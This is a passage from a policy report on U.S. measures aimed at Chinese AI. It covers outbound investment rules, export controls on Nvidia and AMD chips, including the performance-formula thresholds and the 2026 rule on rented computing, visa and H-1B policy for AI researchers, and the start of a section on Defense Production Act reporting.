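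American investors also lose opportunities that foreign competitors keep. Rhodium expects the administration to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly for this reason. Officials learn from notifications what Chinese AI companies are doing and who is funding them, and the Treasury would also lose much of that information if it prohibited nearly every investment now reported to it.

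Neither program applies to an American AI company that raises all its money at home. Such a company could train a more powerful model and post the weights online, where a Chinese company could download them. CFIUS would have no deal to review, and the company would not be breaking the outbound rule.

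## 2018 to 2026: export controls on AI chips and rented computing

Investment screening can stop a Chinese company from buying part of an American chip designer, but it doesn't cover purchases of the designer's chips. Export controls do, and since 2022 they have been the main way the U.S. government tries to slow Chinese AI. Officials have tightened and loosened them several times.

### The 2018 act and the rules under it

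From 2001 to 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) had lapsed, and presidents kept the regulations in force by renewing an emergency under IEEPA every year. Congress ended this arrangement by passing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. According to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the act lets the government regulate exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS handles license applications, and the Defense, State and Energy Departments can object to them. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

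The EAR can require a license because of what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

| Tool | When it applies | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | A listed item is going to certain countries | An Nvidia H100 chip going to China |
| Entity List | The recipient is a named company | Huawei, on the list since 2019 |
| End-use rules | The sender knows of a restricted use | Parts for a Chinese supercomputer |
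| U.S.-person rules | An American supports certain foreign activities | An engineer servicing machines in an advanced Chinese chip plant |
| Foreign direct product rules | A foreign-made item depends on American technology | A chip made in Taiwan |
| Deemed exports | A foreign national in the United States receives controlled technology | A Chinese employee opening a controlled design file |
| Is-informed letters | BIS notifies a company directly | Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 |

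The foreign direct product rules matter most for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The EAR still cover a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it relies on equipment that is such a product. Almost every advanced chip plant relies on such equipment. BIS used such a rule against Huawei in 2020 and wrote one for AI chips in 2022. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

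BIS has less power over what Americans do abroad when no controlled item is involved. The act lets BIS restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military, security or intelligence services. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips could amount to such support and required a license. American equipment makers soon withdrew staff from those plants. BIS would find it harder to stop an American from joining a commercial AI lab in Beijing, because it would have to connect the lab's work to such weapons or services.

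The deemed export rule does not apply to green card holders or refugees. BIS also exempted deemed exports from the license requirements it created for advanced AI chips, so chip companies could keep employing Chinese engineers on that work unless an older control applied.

BIS must base an is-informed letter on one of the end-use or end-user rules. In its August 2022 letter to Nvidia, BIS cited the risk that the company's chips would reach military users in China or Russia. BIS does not have to prove that a particular shipment would reach such users. The public usually learns of such a letter only if the company tells its investors.

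The 2018 act also lets BIS issue rules without first proposing them for comment, as agencies usually must. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that six months' notice of the 2022 chip rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts. BIS usually issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex for all but a few specialists, and one said BIS had not seemed ready to explain it.

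### Two rules and two redesigned chips

The August 2022 letter covered the A100, which was Nvidia's main data center chip at the time, and its successor, the H100. In October BIS issued a public rule that applied to all companies. It controlled certain advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and items meant for Chinese supercomputers (BIS 2022).

The rule covered a chip only if it reached a set level of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia made versions of its chips with the same processing power but slower connections, which it could sell in China without a license. The A800 was an A100 with its connections cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar version of the H100. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

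BIS dropped the connection-speed condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the license requirement to many more countries, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. BIS would normally approve applications for most of the added countries and deny those for China.

The 2023 rule took effect on November 17, but BIS told Nvidia on October 23 that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data center chips.

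### Working the performance formula

The 2023 rule measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

Chip datasheets normally count a multiply-and-add step as two operations, so their figures already include the 2. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. Performing 600 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip some zeros, but the rule uses the "dense" figure.

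A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This measure makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling many small, efficient chips that a buyer can combine.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit, dense) | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
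| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

A data center chip needs a license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The A100's TPP is only slightly above the 4,800 threshold, and the H100's is more than three times the threshold.

For chips in a lower band, a company must notify BIS before selling to China, and BIS can still require a license. The band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 misses the first range by 32 points of TPP and the second by about 0.3 of density. Nvidia designed it to fall just below these thresholds, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

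The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. The formula does not count memory speed. Training a model depends heavily on calculation, but a chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching the weights from memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that the H20's memory made it useful for large-scale deployment. In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

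### The AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may get it through a third country. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to govern the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and large groups of chips. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with several exceptions.

Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits. Most other countries would each have a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips, although approved data center operators could import more. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China, remained largely unable to import the chips.

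The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless they were no more powerful than the best open-weight models. A developer would have needed authorization to copy covered weights, which are vulnerable to theft, to another country. It would not have needed authorization to answer requests from foreign users while the weights stayed in the United States, so most of the industry's foreign sales would have been unaffected.

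Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would burden American companies and offend friendly governments.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters could argue about whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign offices still applied. The rule's worldwide license requirement had absorbed the 2023 requirement, and BIS was no longer enforcing the rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement did still apply, as Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

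### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In July 2025 the administration reversed its H20 decision and said it would grant licenses. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales. AMD, a rival designer, accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an addition to a trade truce with China and a chance to raise revenue.

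On December 8, Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 in return for a 25 percent payment, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2023.

BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. It now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips. BIS attached conditions:

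- The exporter may send China no more than half as much computing power, in a given chip, as it has shipped to American customers.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those from China and seven other places.
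- A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer weights trained on them to users whom the license application did not disclose.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models. Taken literally, the last condition could stop those that rent these chips from doing so, though BIS would struggle to enforce it inside China.

Under the policy, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai case by case but, oddly, presumes that it should refuse an application for the same company's data center in Malaysia.

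### The 25 percent payment

The government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains how this fits with the license policy. The steps are as follows:

1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan. A direct shipment from there to China would face a presumption of denial, because the lighter review applies only to exports from the United States.
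2. Nvidia therefore imports the chip into the United States and pays the tariff.
3. A laboratory tests samples from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to its Chinese customer under a license.

In practice, the tariff in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* falls mainly on chips bound for China. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. Importers can usually recover most of a duty when they re-export the goods, but this tariff allows no such refund. The annex, which GOMSA (2026) reproduces, limits the tariff to two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X.

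The simplest legal objection is that the 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with" an export license application. The White House said the August deal's legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not mention the payment (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). That omission might help the government argue that it charged no fee for the licenses, but it would also leave it without a clear legal basis for collecting the payment.

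The tariff is easier for the government to defend, because the customs service collects it under a different statute, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees on imported oil. The court's 2026 ruling against the IEEPA tariffs did not change that.

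In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that the tariff is still a license fee because an exporter must pay it to use the licensing route. She also doubts that it regulates imports. The proclamation's stated concern is U.S. dependence on foreign chips, but the proclamation exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) likewise describes the December announcement as permission in exchange for payment.

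The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports from any state. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that this clause may not have covered the August deal, since many of the chips would have gone directly from Taiwan to China. By sending the H200 through the United States, the government strengthened its case on the fee ban but weakened its case on the export clause.

A court could probably hear these arguments even though the 2018 act blocks most lawsuits against BIS. Dong notes that judges can still review constitutional claims and clear violations of a specific statutory ban. She lists possible plaintiffs, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American chip buyers who face longer waits, and states that lose tax revenue. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because without the arrangement it might lose the sales altogether.

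### Rented computing before November 2026

A company can train a model on rented chips. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Singapore. Dong cites ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as an example of a Chinese company that trained models on cloud services inside the United States.

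BIS could require a license in some cases. In May 2025 it warned cloud providers that they might need one if they knew a Chinese customer would use a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A commercial chatbot would not usually meet that test.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts rented computing by controlling chip shipments. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In the EAR, "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so a chip seller cannot avoid the requirement just by not asking who the customers are. BIS will decide on license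 applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total across all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 760 of them would exceed the limit. The H800 has the same TPP, so the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 come to about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit.

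Data centers count together if their owner has linked them to share work. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips could run models for many users, but they would be inefficient for training one large model, because chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

The rule also applies when a data center takes on a Chinese customer after receiving the chips. Under the EAR, a change in how an item is used within a foreign country can count as a transfer, for which BIS can require a license. This lets BIS regulate the rental without declaring that remote access is an export. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

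The rules are less clear for data centers inside the United States. BIS's summary refers to overseas data centers, but its description of the license requirement uses the phrase "wherever located". That wording might cover a new chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Virginia. A chip already in Virginia does not cross a border when a Chinese customer rents it, and the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer concerns foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS direct authority over remote access.

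BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. ByteDance and Chinese online retailers use many chips for this. The exemption avoids disrupting ordinary shopping and social media, but a data center owner may struggle to check whether a customer is also training a language model.

The second change requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

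The third change concerns chip factories. In 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was not supposed to make such chips for Huawei. A factory cannot always tell who will end up with a chip or what the finished product will do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS had approved the designer or a trusted packager confirmed that the chip had too few transistors. The November rule removes some of these options for designers from places where AI chips need a license, so Chinese design firms will find it harder to order advanced chips from factories in third countries. An April rule (BIS, 2026) had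 given designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval.

The fourth change formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. An AI developer therefore no longer counts as a critical technology business under the CFIUS rules just because it makes closed weights that the entry covered. Closed models can still be subject to the EAR, which Commerce had used against two of Anthropic's models in June.

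BIS (2026) said in its press release that it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also wrote it. The rule took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over BIS's claims that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. A data center owner that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have a reasonable complaint, but could not use the ordinary route for challenging an agency's decision.

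### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can directly count the chips that smugglers get through.

Figures from court cases are firmer but smaller. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said the network had used false paperwork to hide the chips' destination. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

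Legal sales may reduce smuggling of the chips they cover. But buyers still have a reason to smuggle if they want Blackwell chips or if BIS would reject them as military users. The new rule on renting could also push some Chinese customers from foreign data centers back to the black market.

### Chinese progress and the cost to American companies

Critics say the controls have encouraged China to build the industry the United States wanted to hold back. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that they have accelerated Chinese investment and may have reduced the revenue American companies spend on research. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It also reports that Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips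 even when Washington allows them.

The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. A country's share of its own market rises when imports fall, even if its factories produce no more chips than before. Beijing was also subsidizing domestic chipmaking long before 2022, so some of this investment would have happened without the controls.

Both critics and supporters of the export controls can point to DeepSeek's success. The company trained V3, a strong model, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers found ways to work around the slower connections. Critics conclude that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient. Supporters reply that the H800 kept the H100's full processing power, so V3 shows what a Chinese company could do under a badly drawn rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that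 his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Supporters also worry about gaps in the limits on chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees asked the administration to tighten those limits, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). China has difficulty making advanced chips in large numbers without the best machines, so equipment controls may last longer than controls on any one chip. They also depend more on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines.

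Selling permission to export could make those allies less willing to help. The Dutch and Japanese governments have asked their companies to give up Chinese sales, and those companies can now point out that Nvidia did not have to. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, said the 15 percent deal made American security principles look negotiable "for the right fee", Export Compliance Daily reported.

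The direct cost to Nvidia has been large but bearable. China accounted for $17 billion of its sales, or 13 percent, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and it might have earned $23 billion from the H20 without the April ban, according to Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms*. The company's total revenue still rose from about $130 billion that year to more than $200 billion the next, because other customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it withholds from China, but the controls would cost it far more if supply caught up with demand.

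## From 2020: visas for AI researchers, students and engineers

Export controls can keep a chip out of China, but they do much less about people who know how to design chips or train models. Much of that knowledge is tacit, learned through long practice and hard to write down. Fischer and colleagues note that Taiwan built its chip industry with the help of PhDs from American universities, and that China later hired more than 3,000 chip engineers from Taiwan.

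The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 lets the U.S. government decide which foreigners may come to study or work. Officials have used it to exclude people they suspect of taking technology home and to recruit scientists.

### Two grounds for exclusion

Section 212(a)(3)(A)(i)(II) of the act bars any individual who a consular officer knows, or has reasonable ground to believe, is coming to break the laws on exporting goods, technology or sensitive information. The violation need only be incidental to the trip.

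This bar is narrower for AI than it looks because it depends on export law, which doesn't cover published papers or most university teaching. A student who only wanted to learn from those would not be planning a violation. The government has a stronger case against someone likely to take controlled chip designs back to their home country.

Section 212(f) lets the president suspend the entry of a class of foreigners. The president must find that their entry would be "detrimental" to the United States, but does not have to show that any individual has done anything wrong. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court read this power very broadly when it upheld a ban on travelers from several countries. A president could probably use it to bar, for example, Chinese citizens coming to work on frontier models.

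According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), the Secretary of State can also direct an officer to refuse a visa for security or foreign policy reasons, and can revoke a visa at any time. Revocation can make someone already in the country on a temporary visa deportable.

### How a security review works

Suppose a Chinese graduate applies for a visa to study neural networks at an American university.

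1. A consular officer interviews the applicant and compares the field of study with the Technology Alert List. The current list is classified, but a 2002 version that leaked online includes AI, robotics and neural networks.
2. If the case raises concerns, the officer asks Washington for a security review, known as Visas Mantis. The State Department's manual does not let officers put an application on hold, so the officer formally refuses the visa while the review continues.
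3. Security and intelligence agencies check the applicant, and the State Department sends its advice to the consulate.
4. The officer issues the visa or lets the refusal stand.

An applicant stuck in this process can ask a federal court to order a decision, and most courts have been willing to hear such cases. But courts generally will not review a consular officer's final refusal. Fischer and colleagues found no public record of how often officers use the list to deny visas.

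### The 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students

In May 2020 President Trump used section 212(f) to restrict Chinese graduate students and researchers. The Federal Register's *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020) covers applicants who meet three main conditions: they are Chinese citizens, they want a student (F) or exchange (J) visa for something other than undergraduate study, and they have a link to a Chinese organization that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Current funding from the organization counts as a link, as does past or present study, work or research there.

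The proclamation exempts green card holders, spouses of Americans and people in fields that would not help the Chinese military. It does not name the organizations or fields it covers, so the State Department must identify who is barred. A student can therefore be barred because of where he took his first degree, even if he never did military research.

CSET estimated that the policy would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. The estimate, which CSET called low-confidence, assumed that officials would target 11 universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List and treat every scientific field as relevant. The American Action Forum's *The Immigration Suspension Impacting Chinese International Students* (2020) projected a much smaller effect, about 3,000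 of the 300,000 Chinese students in the country.

The government has published little that would settle the matter. CNN's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* cites a State Department figure of at least 1,000 students banned in 2020. The law firm Law and Border says the department had revoked about 1,000 existing visas by that fall. If the State Department figure counts only those revocations, it leaves out applicants who were refused and students who never applied, so it does not contradict CSET's estimate.

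The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration kept enforcing it. Binghamton University still lists it among the entry restrictions that affect its students. No president appears to have ended it, so it was probably still in force in December 2026.

### Student visas in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* calculated that this could affect more than 100,000 students, over a third of those from China and Hong Kong, if officials counted all 18 technologies on the government's critical list as critical fields. In August President Trump changed course and said the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, about twice as many as it had.

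The government revoked thousands of student visas in 2025 under a policy known as "Catch and Revoke", the Congressional Research Service reports. It revoked more than 100,000 visas of all kinds in the administration's first year. These campaigns had little to do with AI or stolen technology. Officials looked for students who had allegedly misused their visas, some of whom had joined protests over the war in Gaza. In April 2025 immigration officials also canceled the status records of several thousand students, many of whom had only minor police records. They restored the status records after judges across the country ruled against the government.

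Entry bans based on nationality also affect AI researchers. A December 2025 proclamation expanded these bans (Federal Register, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals*, 2025). According to NAFSA's *Proclamation December 16 2025 travel ban effective January 1 2026*, 20 countries are under a partial ban, which covers student and exchange visas for nearly all of them. Iran, whose graduates often study engineering in the United States, is under a full ban. China and India, the two largest sources of foreign students, are under neither.

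The administration also tried to replace a decades-old policy that let students stay as long as they were making normal progress in their studies. The new rule would admit them for a fixed period, which the 2025 draft capped at four years, although many PhDs take longer. Students who needed more time would have to apply for it. A federal judge temporarily blocked the rule on September 14, 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

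### The $100,000 H-1B fee

Technology companies hire many foreign engineers on H-1B visas, which are for jobs that normally require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, and the government holds a lottery when employers ask for more. Universities are exempt from the limit.

In September 2025 President Trump barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employer paid $100,000. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. The proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), relied mainly on section 212(f). It argued that companies used the program to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers, and that this threatened national security by discouraging Americans from careers in science and technology.

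The payment comes to about $33,000 a year over a three-year visa. A frontier AI company could easily afford that for a senior researcher, but a startup or a university might not be able to. The Department of Homeland Security can waive the payment for a person, a company or a whole industry if it finds that the hiring is in the national interest. The department could therefore exempt AI developers as a group or favor one over another.

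Judges disagreed about whether the fee was legal. One in Washington upheld it in December 2025. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized. His reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's February ruling against the IEEPA tariffs. In July an appeals court declined to suspend Sorokin's decision, though few employers had ever paid the fee (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A judge in California separately threw out the agencies' policies for carrying out the fee because the agencies had skipped required rulemaking steps (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

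The administration has looked for a safer legal basis. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a charge of $103,265 under a different section of the act, which lets the department recover the cost of its immigration services. The charge would fall on different people and would raise about $8.8 billion a year if employers still filled all 85,000 places.

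| New H-1B worker | 2025 proclamation | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer abroad, hired by a company | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Graduate already in the U.S. on a student visa, hired by a company | No payment | $103,265 |
| Researcher abroad, hired by a university | $100,000 | No payment |

The proposal would probably hurt AI companies more than the proclamation did, because they recruit heavily from American graduate schools.

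In September President Trump extended the original H-1B fee until September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), although the courts had already blocked it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). He also ordered agencies to scrutinize H-1B employers that had laid off Americans (Law360, *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*).

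Since early 2026, the H-1B lottery has given better odds to jobs with higher wages relative to others in the same occupation and area, which helps well-paid AI engineers.

### Visas that bring researchers in

Operation Paperclip was the most aggressive American effort to recruit foreign scientists. It brought roughly 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the country between 1945 and 1990. President Truman approved it partly to stop the Soviet Union, Britain and France from hiring them first.

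AI researchers today have several less dramatic routes:

- The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability". An applicant needs a major prize or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as influential research or a high salary. It has no annual limit, and the H-1B fee does not apply to it.
- The EB-1 is a green card for a similar group. Those with extraordinary ability can apply without an employer.
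- The national interest waiver lets someone with an advanced degree or exceptional ability get a green card without a job offer. The applicant must show that the work is important to the country, that he or she is well placed to do it, and that waiving the usual requirements would benefit the United States.
- Optional Practical Training lets foreign students work for a year after graduating, or three years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

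President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to speed up visas for people coming to study or work on AI, clarify how AI experts could qualify for the O-1 and EB-1, and update the H-1B rules. Homeland Security finished the H-1B update in December 2024, and the new regulation stayed in place when President Trump revoked the order.

Trump has used the same green card categories to raise money. Under his Gold Card program, announced in September 2025, officials were to treat a gift to the government of $1 million from an applicant, or $2 million from an employer, as evidence that the applicant qualified.

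### What needs Congress

The executive branch has far more freedom to keep people out than to let more people in. It can suspend entry, refuse and revoke visas, and tighten screening without Congress. In December 2025, for example, the State Department began requiring all H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public.

An administration can also interpret the criteria for the O-1, the EB-1 and the waiver more generously. The program that lets foreign students work after graduation depends on a regulation, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2022, so an administration could lengthen, shorten or end the program by issuing a new regulation. Fischer and colleagues list writing the program into law as one option for keeping AI graduates in the country.

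Only Congress can raise the H-1B limit or the number of employment green cards, which is about 140,000 a year including those for workers' family members. By law, people from any one country can normally receive only 7 percent of these green cards, so an Indian or Chinese researcher can meet every requirement and still wait years for one. A special visa for foreigners who agree to work on government AI projects, another option on the list, would probably also need a new law.

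Applicants may be unable to get a green card even when Congress has made one available. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries, saying that too many immigrants from those countries used welfare. The pause had no general exception for scientists, and plaintiffs sued over it in February.

### Talent and theft

Foreigners held 26.1 percent of American computer and mathematics jobs in 2019, according to the H-1B proclamation. Their share of leading AI researchers is higher. The think tank MacroPolo examined researchers who published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of those at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of the best corporate researchers no longer publish, but American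 AI research clearly depends on foreign talent.

In a 2019 survey, nearly 70 percent of AI researchers based in the United States called visa and immigration issues a serious problem for AI research there. Researchers in other countries were significantly less likely to say this about their own. About 500 people who had published at leading conferences responded, roughly one in six of those invited. People with visa trouble may have been more likely to respond. The survey measured opinions, not how many researchers left or stayed away.

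*Policy actions against international students* (2026), by AAU, an association of research universities, reports that new international enrollment fell by 17 percent in the 2025-26 academic year and graduate enrollment by 12 percent. These figures cover every subject, and cost and foreign competition also affect where students go. According to the US-China Education Trust, Chinese enrollment had already fallen from nearly 300,000 in 2019 to 277,000 in 2024, before the 2025 measures.

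Established researchers seem to have been slower to leave. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. A fall in student numbers would take several years to show up in a group like this one.

The fear of theft has some basis. Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese startups. A jury convicted him in January 2026. But Ding had joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files in 2022, so a visa officer could hardly have predicted the theft. Limits on what employees can download would have been more useful than visa screening.

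Fischer and colleagues report that most large-scale transfers of data and intellectual property happen through hacking, investments and acquisitions rather than through individuals. A visa ban is better suited to stopping the transfer of tacit knowledge, which hackers cannot copy. Even then, the ban works only if the person cannot learn the same skills elsewhere, and a researcher denied a visa may join a Chinese laboratory instead.

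More generous visas also carry a risk. The China analyst Matt Sheehan has argued that green cards could encourage Chinese PhDs to try working in China, since they could always come back, whereas an H-1B gives them a reason to stay in the United States for several years. But green card holders can lose their status if they stay away too long, and an H-1B worker who loses a job normally has only 60 days to find another or leave.

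The 2020 proclamation is hard to justify on this evidence unless the universities it targets produce far more spies than others. If CSET's estimate is right, the proclamation turns away thousands of students a year because of their affiliations, and the government has published no count of the thefts it has prevented. Individual screening turns away fewer talented people for each suspect it stops, but it depends on what agencies know about a 22-year-old with no work history. The government can apply the deemed export rules to people already in the country. In June 2026, it used export controls to bar an AI company's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

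## 2023 to 2025: compulsory reporting and emergency powers

Visa rules, export controls and investment screening all depend on a foreign person, buyer or investor, so the government learns little from them about what an American company is training at home on its own chips. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers of the largest models report what they were training. The Commerce Department also proposed using IEEPA, the emergency law behind most American sanctions, to learn which foreigners were training large models on American cloud services. Commerce had not finished the regulations for either measure when President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

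### What is left of the Defense Production Act

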